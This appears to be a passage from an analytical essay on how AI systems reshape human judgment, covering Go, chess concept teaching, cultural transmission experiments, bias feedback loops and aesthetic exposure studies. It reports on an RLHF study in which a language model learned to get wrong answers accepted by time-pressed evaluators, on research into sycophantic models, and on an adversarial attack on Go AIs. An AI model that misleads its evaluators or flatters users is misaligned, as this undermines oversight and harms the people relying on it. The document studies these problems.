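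KataGo is also badly wrong about some positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to beat it. The program learned to steer games towards positions where a group of KataGo's stones forms a closed ring, which KataGo evaluates as safe even when it is about to be captured. This worked even when KataGo searched with ten million simulated continuations per move. One of the researchers, an experienced Go player, then learned to do it by hand and won convincingly against a range of superhuman programs.

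KataGo's developer trained it on these positions, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the attack still won 56% of games against a May 2024 version of KataGo with a large search budget. A human could easily have played the positions correctly. Morse said in 2026 that the obvious forms of the trick no longer work, though he expects many less obvious weaknesses remain.

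An attacker has to steer the game into these rings, so the rings probably have little effect on averages taken over millions of ordinary moves. But one trick beat several programs, which means that strong programs can share a blind spot. Agreement between a study that used Leela Zero and one that used KataGo is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent judges would be.

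At least one top player still disagrees with KataGo, the program used as a yardstick for human play. Morse recalls that Shin Jinseo, commenting on his own world championship games, would sometimes call one of its recommendations an error and give the move he thought was correct. To do this, a player needs a judgment of the position that does not come from the program, and a community that had only copied its machines would lack that judgment.

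### New sequences from old openings

People who worry that AI makes culture uniform and people who think it makes culture richer can both cite Go. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* that much of such disagreement comes from confusing novelty with diversity. Novelty is how far a single work departs from earlier ones, and diversity is how much the works in a population differ from each other. If every professional dropped an old opening for the same new one, their early games with it would be novel but not diverse.

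Shin and colleagues measured novelty, while Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, measured the diversity of openings in 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. He classified each game by its first two moves, treating rotations and reflections of the board as the same. Only 256 pairs of moves occurred, and eight of them account for 90% of the games. His measure of diversity is the number of equally popular openings that would give the same spread, which is about 11 for the whole database.

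This number was at its lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and it rose moderately after the programs arrived. Beheim also measured how much the mix of openings changed from year to year. This change spiked in 2018 and has since returned to its level before AlphaGo. No new family of openings appeared. Most of the loss of variety in openings came before the programs arrived, though someone who had only the data since 2000 might blame the programs for the uniform openings of recent play.

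Beheim links the decline to how players are connected. Diversity peaked in the early 1980s, when the playing population was about half its present size and consisted of many small communities. The internet era brought a few large communities, where a good idea can spread everywhere and displace its rivals. This is a correlation over a few historical periods, and changes to the rules, such as the points that compensate the player who moves second, may also have contributed. Even so, the order of events suggests that superhuman programs did not start the decline.

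The two studies can both be right. The novelty measure covers up to 60 moves of a game and Beheim's main measure covers only two, so professionals could have been playing new sequences within old families. His measure would also miss some of the best-known changes, such as the early invasion at the 3-3 point, the spot three lines in from both edges of a corner, which normally comes after the first two moves. Players had long disparaged this invasion because the standard sequence won the corner but gave the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo left out some of the usual exchanges, which kept most of the territory while giving the opponent less influence, and this caused a great stir among professionals. But Beheim also mapped whole openings to a depth of 50 moves, and there too he found existing clusters growing a little but no new ones.

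Later Go programs trained without any human games, yet ended up choosing many of the openings that humans had already settled on. Beheim takes this as a sign that players had found good openings over centuries of collective play. Players' judgment of openings therefore had to change less than many expected in 2016.

Go opening play has also changed more at a time when no machine was involved. In 1933 two young professionals, Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen, began a style that stressed speed and the centre of the board. Rapley (2025), in *Shinfuseki*, writes that the style was controversial at first and then attracted both amateurs and professionals, though he argues that its history was more complicated than the usual story of a revolution. In Beheim's data, far more new openings appeared in the early 20th century than in the years after AlphaGo, and most of the early ones had died out by the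 1990s.

Sometimes a single authority was enough to change how professionals played. In 1996 Go Seigen, by then one of the most admired players of the century, said a certain eighth move was worse than the alternatives. The move had been growing in popularity and had a respectable record of wins, but professionals soon stopped playing it. They may have understood his reasons or just trusted his reputation. Their games would look the same either way, and the same uncertainty applies to players who now follow KataGo.

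### Strength and style

Nearly everything so far concerns strength. Style is harder to measure, but Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) attempt it in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*. They measure what they call strategic tension, meaning how much different parts of the board depend on each other. They treat a position as a network whose nodes are groups of connected stones and areas that neither side yet controls. To find the links, they have KataGo forecast who will end up with each point, then add a stone at a random place and see which forecasts change together. The tension is the network's largest eigenvalue, which grows when many parts are strongly linked. When tension is low, a player can deal with each fight separately, but when it is high, one move can affect several fights.

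In professional Go games from 1980 to 2026, tension was fairly stable until 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its old level. Since 2016, tension in professional games has been close to Leela Zero's level, which is slightly higher. Cerioli and colleagues argue that the rise is a change of style and cannot come from greater skill alone, because tension falls as players get stronger. They found this decline across human ranks from beginner to expert, and say that tension also falls when a program searches more deeply.

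Cerioli and colleagues attribute the rise in tension to learning from AI, but the timing only partly supports this. Tension began to rise eight years before AlphaGo, when programs were still much weaker than professionals, who could learn little from them. The study used about 150 games for each four-year period and had no comparison group of players unexposed to AI. Whether professionals have become more like machines also depends on which habits are compared. Recent professionals place their stones slightly closer to the previous move than earlier ones did, and more often in contact with the opponent's stones. The mixed group of tournament programs plays farther from the previous move than humans do, and less often in contact.

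Even if the programs did cause the rise, professionals may not have acquired a new taste. They may still be playing to win, but with a better estimate of the risk, having learned that leaving several fights unsettled is less dangerous than they used to think. Their standard may instead have changed, so that they now enjoy complicated games. Or their opponents may be responsible, since one player who refuses to settle a fight makes the whole board tense for both. Researchers cannot tell these explanations apart from records of moves, because each would produce the same games.

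Because the aim of Go is fixed, when players' judgments change, it is probably more often because they estimate moves better than because they value different things. Professionals who rejected the early 3-3 invasion thought it lost too much, and those who now play it have revised that opinion without having to value anything new. This makes Go a favourable case for learning from machines, but a poor guide to fields where people disagree about the aim.

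People may still value things in Go besides winning. Beheim points out that the programs' advice ignores elegance, excitement and how tiring a position is to play, because winning is their only objective. He compares this with basketball and baseball, where statistical analysis improved teams' results but made the games duller to watch. None of these studies asked players what they find beautiful, so they could not have detected whether that had changed.

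In one case, the players' preferences changed the machine. AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, so it would give up points when it was ahead. Lantz remembers taking this as a deep insight and concluding that humans should have been thinking about probabilities instead of counting points. KataGo forecasts both the chance of winning and the score. According to Morse, this made it much more useful for study, since humans judge a game by counting points, and players became so attached to it that they donated computing power for its training. KataGo also considers the score when it chooses a move, so it plays less slackly than AlphaGo when ahead. This is a mild form of co-adaptation in which players kept their habit of judging by points.

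Morse sees a bigger change in how weaker players think about moves. Morse says many now believe that every position has a right answer, and are far too confident about a move once KataGo supports it. When Morse was learning, players guessed why they had lost a game and tested the guess in the next one. Stronger players still work this way, forming a theory, checking it with KataGo, and trying to explain the result when they are wrong. This is one experienced teacher's account, but if it is accurate, some weaker players now approve moves that they do not understand well enough to judge. Those moves are outside their endorsed region even though they would play them.

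### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematicians can check AI output more reliably than Go players can. AI systems now write proofs of open problems, and a proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step, can confirm them. KataGo's estimate of a position can be wrong, but if a sound checker accepts a proof, the theorem is true as stated. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but otherwise a persuasive false proof is unlikely to mislead anyone who uses a checker.

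But a proof checker tests only whether a proof is correct. Mathematicians also want a proof to show why a theorem is true, and they have to decide which theorems are worth proving. The argument about explanation is older than AI. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Many mathematicians accepted the result but were dissatisfied, because no one could read through the cases and see why the theorem was true.

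Mathematicians could begin to accept more theorems that nobody can explain and still care as much about explanation, since they may accept a theorem as true and go on looking for a better proof. A count of accepted theorems would not show whether they care less, but what they do after a proof checker has finished might. If they work through the argument, simplify it and prove the result again in their own way, they still want an explanation. If they move straight on to the next problem, their standard for a finished piece of mathematics may have dropped, though they may also just be short of time.

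The Go record gives some reason to expect that a formally checked proof would teach people little by itself. Korean professionals hardly improved while they had only AlphaGo's moves, but improved once they could ask a program about alternatives. A formal proof contains more than a list of moves because it includes every step, but the steps can be so small and numerous that a reader can confirm each one without seeing the idea. The Go players learned by trying other moves and seeing what went wrong. The equivalent in mathematics would be to drop an assumption and ask the system where the proof breaks. This is only an analogy, and Go professionals had a clear incentive to learn because it helped them win games.

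Gangloff compared older and recent papers and found no sign of a change in which theorems mathematicians find interesting, but the recent papers run only to August 2026. In Go, professionals' moves first improved markedly a year and a half after AlphaGo's victory, so a shift in mathematicians' taste that began in 2026 might not be visible yet. Gangloff's weights also describe which results people single out, and would not show whether people had become more willing to leave a result unexplained.

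## Controlled experiments where answers can be scored

Go records show what professionals played after they began to study with programs, but not why a particular player changed. In an experiment, researchers decide who sees a machine's work and what that work contains. If the task also has a correct answer, they can check whether people's judgments moved towards the truth or away from it. Researchers have run such experiments with chess, a points game, quick visual judgments and the grading of AI answers. People learned something useful in some of them and something false in others.

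### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero taught itself chess and plays it far better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

They treat a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can teach and another can use. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the numbers that AlphaZero's neural network computes for a position. To choose a move, AlphaZero combines this network with a search through possible continuations, settling on one line of play and rejecting others. Let z⁺(t) stand for the network's internal numbers t moves into the chosen line, and z⁻(t) for the numbers at the same depth in a rejected line. Schut and colleagues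 look for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfies:

> v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every depth t.

Such a vector represents a concept that is at least as present at each step of the chosen line as in the rejected one. For plans that work by preventing something, the researchers reverse this condition, so the concept is at most as present in the chosen line. Keeping the vector small sets most of its entries to zero, which leaves irrelevant features out of the concept.

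Many of the vectors this procedure produces describe something players already know or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, to find concepts that AlphaZero learned late in training. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in fewer than one in five of the concept's example positions. The earlier version trained on some of the examples and was tested on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. Finally, they kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce its vector more accurately than patterns from grandmasters' games could, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

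The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, whom the researchers thank by name in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved the puzzles without help. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or explained the concept in words. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

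| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51, though these numbers are small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If teaching had no effect, and each of the ten concepts that changed was equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because with these counts the ordinary standard error across 13 concepts cannot be much below 0.32. At best, the gain would still be more than twice its standard error, but that is weaker evidence than the published figure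 suggests. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

The grandmasters also had no control group. The student programs did, and those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less than those trained on a concept's examples. The researchers also divided the grandmasters' puzzles between the first and last stages at random, so the later puzzles were not systematically easier. But a grandmaster who has just seen a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions may only have learned to expect a surprising answer. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely in top players, who look for unobvious moves anyway. They could have checked by including puzzles in the last stage from a concept the player had not studied. If the player had improved as much on those, the gain would have come from a general change in how they approached the puzzles.

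Agreement with AlphaZero is also an imperfect measure of good chess. AlphaZero assumes a perfect opponent and doesn't tire, so it will choose slow, complicated plans. A grandmaster playing a human with a clock running will often prefer a move that is easier to play correctly. In the last stage, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, which counted as a failure. A higher score could therefore mean that a player now saw more in the position, or that they had become more willing to play for the kind of advantage AlphaZero plays for.

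One concept shows that a player can learn without a stated rule. In one of its puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king, so in one continuation White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved. This grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the teaching and two of four new ones after it. Schut and colleagues describe the concept only roughly and say it is not clear exactly what its examples have in common.

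Another concept, which involved preferring space to material, did not transfer. Before the teaching, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle based on this concept, but in a later puzzle the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move because Black seemed able to keep an extra pawn.

### Passing a machine's discovery from person to person

The chess experiment ended with the last puzzles, so it could not show whether the players would keep the new ideas or pass them on. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues studied both questions in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2026; first reported in a 2025 preprint), using a game that none of their 1,155 participants had played before.

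The player makes ten moves through a network of 12 positions joined by arrows. Each arrow adds or subtracts a set number of points, from −50 to +400, and the player sees only the arrows that leave their current position. A player who avoids losses can collect at most 200 points per move, or 2,000 in all. The arrows worth 400 lie beyond at least three losses of 50. A player who takes those three losses first and then gains 400 on each of the other seven moves can reach 2,650. Every network is new to the person playing it, so players can't memorise a route and have to learn a general strategy.

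People almost never find this strategy on their own. Brinkmann and colleagues also trained a simple learning program on 1,000 networks, which took about five minutes. The program first learned to avoid losses, as people do, and then learned to accept early losses in exchange for larger gains later.

The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, all the players were human. In the other 15, three of the eight players in the first generation were copies of the trained program, and everyone else was human. From the second generation on, players saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. They watched a replay of the chosen player's moves, repeated them, solved the same network alone and saw how their result compared. After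 doing this on four networks, they solved four new ones, and the next generation could learn from those solutions. Part of their pay depended on how well those learners did.

Among the 600 people in human-only populations, one person found the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 populations that began with machines, the strategy reached the next generation, and in nine it lasted to the final generation. Machines were present only in the first generation, so every teacher from the third generation on was human. Players in the generation that learned directly from the machines scored on average about 405 points more than their counterparts in human-only populations. Three generations later, the advantage was about 229 points.

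Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a strategy discovered by a machine to last in a human population. It must be hard enough to find that people would not discover it without the machine. People must be able to learn it and pass it on. Its advantage must be visible, so that people choose to learn it. They say the protein-folding program AlphaFold does not meet the second condition, because scientists use its predictions but it has not yet given them new intuitions about how proteins fold.

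The experiment met all three conditions by design, so it shows that they are enough in this game, but not that each is necessary. The evidence for their necessity comes from pilot versions and a simulation. In the pilots, people found easy strategies without help and could not learn ones that required long, exact sequences of moves. In the simulation, which is in Brinkmann and colleagues' preprint, adding machines made no lasting difference when learners picked a teacher at random instead of the highest scorer. In the experiment itself, 86.7% of participants picked the highest scorer.

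An earlier experiment by members of the same group had the opposite result. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022) arranged 177 people in chains, where each player saw the previous player's solution to a network and then had 15 seconds to enter their own. In half the chains, the second player was an algorithm that was more willing than people to accept losses. The next player did better, but the gain soon disappeared down the chain because people copied solutions that began with a large loss less faithfully. The researchers had set the algorithm to perform only about as well as a person overall, and players had only one predecessor to copy and one attempt at each network. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered, but this one shows that people don't automatically keep what a machine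 shows them.

Whether a strategy survives after the machines are gone is a demanding test of learning, because people can score well while a machine is present by copying its answer or deferring to it. Here the answer to one network was no use on the next, and there was no machine to defer to after the first generation. The strategy could reach the final generation only if, several times in a row, someone learned it well enough to use it on unfamiliar networks and to teach it to a stranger by demonstration.

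*Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Bastani and colleagues in which students with help from GPT-4 solved more mathematics problems during practice, but then did worse alone than students who had never had that help. A test that ended while the students still had GPT-4 would have shown only the improvement.

In the points game, Brinkmann and colleagues judged whether a population had kept the strategy by its best player's average score, so one good player per generation was enough. They measured understanding separately, using participants' written descriptions of their approach. Three people who did not know which population a description came from checked whether it mentioned accepting losses on purpose. In the populations that had begun with machines, 30% to 50% of players in each later generation mentioned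 it. In the human-only populations almost nobody did, except in the one where somebody had discovered the strategy.

The next generation never saw those written descriptions, so the rule cannot have been passed on through them. They suggest that many players had grasped the idea, though more than half in a typical generation did not put it into words. Some of the players who did not may have been imitating a pattern of moves without knowing why it worked, and others may have understood it but written about something else.

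Thomas Eisenmann, one of the lead researchers, argues in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026) that comprehensible machine discoveries can help people develop new skills, whereas many people expect AI to make them more dependent. The experiment supports his claim about new skills, but it could not measure dependence because no group kept its machines. It also used a game in which the best strategy was good by definition and players could see the score. A population that chose teachers by a misleading score would have preserved a bad strategy in the same way.

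### Learning from an accurate machine and a biased one

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people in which the researchers controlled whether the AI was right or wrong.

In the first experiment, people saw 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sad, but the 50 participants called 53% of all the sets sad. Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it called 65% of new sets sad. The network was capable of the task, since one trained on the correct answers was 96% accurate with almost no bias.

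The bias grew because the human answers were inconsistent. Suppose people answered at random but said "sad" 53% of the time. A network trained to predict those answers is most accurate if it always says "sad", which turns a bias of 3 points into one of 50. When Glickman and Sharot trained a network on random answers like these, it said "sad" every time. When they trained it on correct answers with 3% switched to "sad", the bias stayed at 3 points. A system that learns from people's judgments may therefore exaggerate their shared tendencies more when those judgments are less consistent.

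A new group of 50 people then did the task alongside the network that had learned from human answers. They gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change their mind. Glickman and Sharot focused mainly on the answers people gave before they saw the network's. The share of these answers that were sad rose from 49.9% before the network was introduced to an average of 56.3% while it was there, and reached 61.4% in the last block of trials. No such bias developed when people did the same task with answers from other humans.

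The network's output and people's beliefs about it both contributed to the rise in sad answers. When Glickman and Sharot presented the network as another person, the share of sad answers rose less, to 55.3% in the last block. When they presented human answers as coming from an AI, the share rose to 54.6%, although the same kind of answers had no effect when labelled as human. People also changed their answer in about a third of disagreements with the network, compared with 11% of disagreements with a person. Glickman and Sharot point out that this may be reasonable, since someone who believes the AI is better at the task has reason to learn from it.

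Glickman and Sharot's experiment ran only one cycle of what they call a feedback loop. People's answers trained a network, which then influenced other people. The researchers did not train a second network on those people's answers, so the "snowball effect" they describe is an extrapolation. It is plausible, but the network would have to keep exaggerating the bias faster than people corrected themselves. Participants had largely lost their initial bias on their own during the practice blocks, before any network was involved.

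In the second experiment, 120 people watched 100 moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. On each trial they gave their own estimate, then decided how much weight to give an algorithm's estimate before seeing it. One algorithm always gave the correct percentage, one overestimated it by about 25 percentage points on average, and one was correct on average but noisy. Each person did 30 trials with each algorithm.

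| | Average lean to the right, in points | Average size of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, at the start | 0.62 | 15.03 |
| With the accurate algorithm | 1.26 | 13.48 |
| With the biased algorithm | 2.66 | 14.73 |
| With the noisy algorithm | 1.15 | 14.36 |

The accurate algorithm made people's own estimates more accurate, and the biased one made their estimates lean to the right. Both effects grew with exposure. In follow-up experiments with 50 people each, five blocks with the accurate algorithm reduced the average error by about 3.6 points, and five blocks with the biased one produced a lean of about 5 points. People gave their own estimates before seeing the algorithm's, so the effects reflect changes in their judgment rather than copying.

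People's errors were slightly smaller on average with the biased algorithm than when they worked alone. Before using the algorithm, people were often wrong by 15 points in either direction, and a two-point bias hardly changes the average size of such errors. An overseer who checked only average accuracy would therefore have missed the bias. It would matter when many judgments are added together, because errors in opposite directions cancel out but a shared bias does not.

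People said afterwards that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had equal influence when measured from their answers. People were thus less aware of the biased algorithm's influence. Asking them whether a machine has changed their judgment is therefore likely to miss the changes they would most want to know about.

In a third experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of financial managers. White men appeared in 85% of the results, though they make up a much smaller share of the profession. Participants chose which of six people, of different races and sexes, was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose white men 32% of the time before briefly seeing the generated pictures and 38% afterward, while a group that saw abstract patterns did not show this increase. The correct answer is less exact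 here than with dots, but the choices moved away from the real proportions.

Glickman and Sharot did not test how long these effects last. The five-point lean after a short session with a machine might disappear overnight, and so might the improvement from the accurate algorithm.

### Training a model on people's approval

In the dots experiment, people changed while the algorithm stayed the same. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a September 2024 study whose models are now far out of date, training changed the model, and people judged each answer once. RLHF raised evaluators' approval of the model's answers but hardly made the answers more correct.

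The two tasks were answering questions about long passages and solving programming problems, and the researchers knew the correct answers to both. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was right. After the training, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. Evaluators would probably have caught more of the errors if they had had an afternoon to test each program, so the study measures how people judge under time pressure. But people overseeing a system that works much faster than they do will usually be under time pressure too.

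*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* also reports, in an appendix, an experiment that changed only what the training rewarded. The model received a reward if and only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, training did not reward better explanations, and the model's explanations were generally unconvincing, so evaluators often said they were unsure. The misleading answers in the main experiment therefore came from the reward, not from training in general. The experiment also shows that a more accurate model does not automatically improve people's estimates, because an evaluator who is unsure about a correct answer has learned little from it. Go professionals similarly learned little from AlphaGo's moves alone.

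Later work has mostly looked at flattery, a related problem, and has not repeated this measurement. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that the evaluators behind a widely used set of training data were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training AI systems to satisfy a model of such preferences sometimes made their answers less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model many people used, because the update had made it excessively flattering.

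Flattery can also affect how people handle conflict. Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that flattering answers were common across leading models and made people less ready to take responsibility and repair a conflict with someone else. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a review of the research, reports that these answers also increased people's trust in the AI, preference for it and dependence on it. If developers train on those preferences, people would be rewarding behaviour that is bad for them. This is closer to co-adaptation than the 2024 study, though quarrels between people rarely have an answer that researchers can score.

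### What separates improvement from harm

| Experiment | What the machine learned from, or how researchers set it | What people saw about results | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess concepts | Results of games against itself | AlphaZero's answers | More moves that matched AlphaZero's |
| Points game | Points scored | Their own and other players' scores | Higher scores, lasting in 9 of 15 populations |
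| Dots, accurate algorithm | Set to the correct answer | The algorithm's answers | Smaller errors |
| Dots, biased algorithm | Set to overestimate | The algorithm's answers | A lean in the same direction |
| Faces | People's slightly biased answers | The network's answers | A stronger bias |
| Grading AI answers | A prediction of people's approval | Nothing | More wrong answers accepted |

The researchers had an outside score for the dots, the faces and the graded answers, but it did not protect the participants, who never saw it. The existence of a correct answer therefore cannot be what separates the good cases from the bad. In the points game, people saw the score constantly and used it to choose whom to learn from and to check whether the strategy worked for them. This feedback is probably a strong protection against misled estimates, since a player who learned a losing strategy would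 see their points fall.

People can improve without feedback, however. The accurate dots algorithm helped people who got no other information about the right answer, and the grandmasters improved by studying only AlphaZero's moves. In both cases people learned whatever the machine showed them, and they improved because the machine was good. Without feedback, they had no way to tell a good machine from a bad one.

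None of these experiments varied the feedback while keeping the machine the same. The dots task would suit such a test, with half the people who work with the biased algorithm also learning the correct percentage after each trial. If their bias disappeared, feedback would be the likely reason. If it persisted, the protection people seem to get from scores would be weaker than the points game suggests.

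Being able to state the rule is a less reliable guide. The grandmasters improved on concepts that even the researchers could not fully describe. In the points game, many people who could not or did not state the strategy probably still used it. People can also state a false rule clearly. Someone who had worked with the biased algorithm might have said "more dots go right than you would think", which would accurately describe what they had learned but be wrong about the dots. Stating a rule helps mainly because it lets other people test it. For example, some players wrote that early losses lead to larger gains, and anyone could check this claim on a new network.

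What the machine learned from predicts the outcome better than any of these factors. AlphaZero and the program in the points game learned from results that human opinion could not alter. The face network learned from people's judgments and the language model from predictions of their approval, and both picked up a human weakness and made it worse. Two of the comparisons are direct, because the researchers changed the training and kept the task the same. The same face network had a bias of 15 points when it learned from human answers and 1 point when it learned from correct ones, and the language model became more correct when it was rewarded for correctness.

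Many open-ended systems would have to learn at least partly from people, because no program can score how interesting a research idea is. In this respect, proposals to steer a search by human interest or approval are closer to the face network than to AlphaZero. The experiments give a reason to expect such systems to exaggerate people's existing leanings, but they were short and each tested influence in only one direction. In the grading study only the model changed, and in the others only the people changed, after the machine had finished training. In a system that people steer for months, both would change together, and people would have fewer unaffected judgments to help them notice the change.

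## Experiments on taste and on the boundaries of concepts

Glickman and Sharot's dots task had a correct answer, but there is none for how beautiful a painting is or exactly when a request becomes unethical. Researchers can still control what people see and record how their judgments change. If people come to like whatever they see often, their growing approval of a system's work is little evidence of its quality. Their approval is better evidence if repeated viewing helps them notice what is good and bad.

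### Liking what is familiar

People tend to like things more once they have come across them, even if they don't remember doing so. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect and have found it with nonsense words, polygons and photographs of people. Cutting (2003) asked whether it also helps keep famous paintings famous.

Cutting took 66 pictures from the collection of Gustave Caillebotte, a French painter who bought his friends' work. He paired each with another picture by the same artist, similar in date, style and subject. To estimate how often people might have seen each picture, he and an assistant searched the libraries of Cornell University and counted 4,232 reproductions in 980 books. He showed the pairs to 166 students, who preferred the more often reproduced picture 59% of the time. The preference was stronger when the difference in reproductions was larger. Students said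 they recognised fewer than 3% of the pictures, and recognition did not predict what they liked.

Publishers might reproduce some paintings more often because they are better, and students might prefer them for the same reason. Cutting tested children aged six to nine, who had seen little Impressionist art, and they chose the more reproduced picture only 51% of the time. This is weak evidence against that explanation, since children may not judge paintings as adults do, and these children seemed to prefer bright colours.

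His classroom experiment is better evidence. During 21 lectures he showed another class the less reproduced picture of each pair four times and the more reproduced one once, for about two seconds each time and without comment. The class then chose the more reproduced picture 48% of the time. Students two years earlier, who had not seen the pictures in lectures, had chosen it 57% of the time for the same pairs. The brief showings, 12 to 84 days before the test, had removed the advantage of the more reproduced pictures.

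Quality may still have an effect. Cutting had closely matched the paintings, all by leading Impressionists, so familiarity could matter more than it would between a masterpiece and a bad painting. In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, a later reply to a critic, he says he left quality out on purpose because he did not know how to measure it. He regards exposure as one of six factors that affect which paintings stay famous, and not the dominant one.

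He also describes a loop in which museums and publishers benefit from showing pictures the public likes, and showing them makes the public like them more. Picbreeder's home page may have worked in a similar way.

However, Cutting's students saw the same paintings several times, while an open-ended system keeps making new ones. The philosopher Bence Nanay argued that growing to like one painting does not mean growing to like others in the same style. Cutting accepted that his experiments had not tested this, but pointed to work by Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc. In that work, people who repeatedly saw certain Chinese characters or polygons came to like those most, but also came to like unseen ones of the same kind a little more. If the same is true of pictures, people could become fond of a system's style without ever seeing the same picture twice, though the effect would probably be smaller than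 in Cutting's classroom.

### Bad art and repeated viewing

Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013), in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, used paintings that they thought differed much more in quality. If familiarity alone makes people like a painting, repeated viewing should make them like both good and bad paintings more. If repeated viewing helps people see what is in a painting, they should like good paintings more and bad ones less. Only the bad paintings can therefore distinguish the two explanations.

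The researchers used 12 landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected 19th-century English painter, as good art and 48 by Thomas Kinkade, a popular American painter whom critics despised, as bad art. According to *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), 57 students saw the paintings in class over seven weeks, some more often than others. The University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* gives a total of over 100 students, including a control group that saw the paintings only in the rating session.

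*The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment*, a paper critical of the experiment, gives the average ratings on a ten-point scale:

| Painter | Control group | Students who had seen the paintings in class |
|---|---|---|
| Kinkade | 5.80 | 4.92 |
| Millais | 5.22 | 5.67 |

The fall for Kinkade was statistically significant, but the rise for Millais was not. Meskin and colleagues suggest that with repeated viewing the students noticed Kinkade's garish colours and hackneyed subjects. But Big Think reports that they claimed only that something other than exposure, possibly an assessment of quality, affects people's judgments.

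That caution was right, because the experiment does not show that exposure works differently for good and bad art. The fall for Kinkade is evidence against the idea that people come to like anything they see often enough, but the researchers found no significant interaction between painter and exposure. Students also liked the Millais paintings they had seen five times slightly less than those they had seen once, although this difference was not significant either. The experiment therefore did not reproduce the usual mere exposure effect even with the good art. Perhaps the students were bored by the end of term, especially with the 48 Kinkade paintings.

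The contrast also depends on who decides which art is bad. Meskin and colleagues relied largely on their own judgment and that of critics, but students seeing the paintings for the first time rated Kinkade above Millais. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* objects that the researchers assumed what they had to prove, and proposes using first ratings to decide which paintings are bad. By that rule, Kinkade would have been the good painter, and the experiment would have shown people coming to like good art less. But the rule assumes that first impressions can be trusted, which is what the experiment was meant to test.

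Cutting objects that one painter cannot represent all bad art, so the finding may be about Kinkade and not about bad painting. He thinks a sound experiment needs at least two good and two bad artists from the same period, with similar results within each pair. Kinkade was much more popular in the United States than in Britain, where the students were, so an American class might have reacted differently.

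In the blog post *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) turn their result into a rough test, under which art is bad if people like it less after seeing it repeatedly. They had considered using the painter Armen Eloyan as another bad example, but dropped him because his pictures grew on them, which by their own test meant he was not bad. A researcher who drops every supposedly bad artist whose work grows on people will always find that people like bad art less over time. The test would be just as unhelpful for someone who had come to like an AI system's pictures after a year with them, because it would classify the pictures as good even if the person's standards had drifted.

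### When examples become rare

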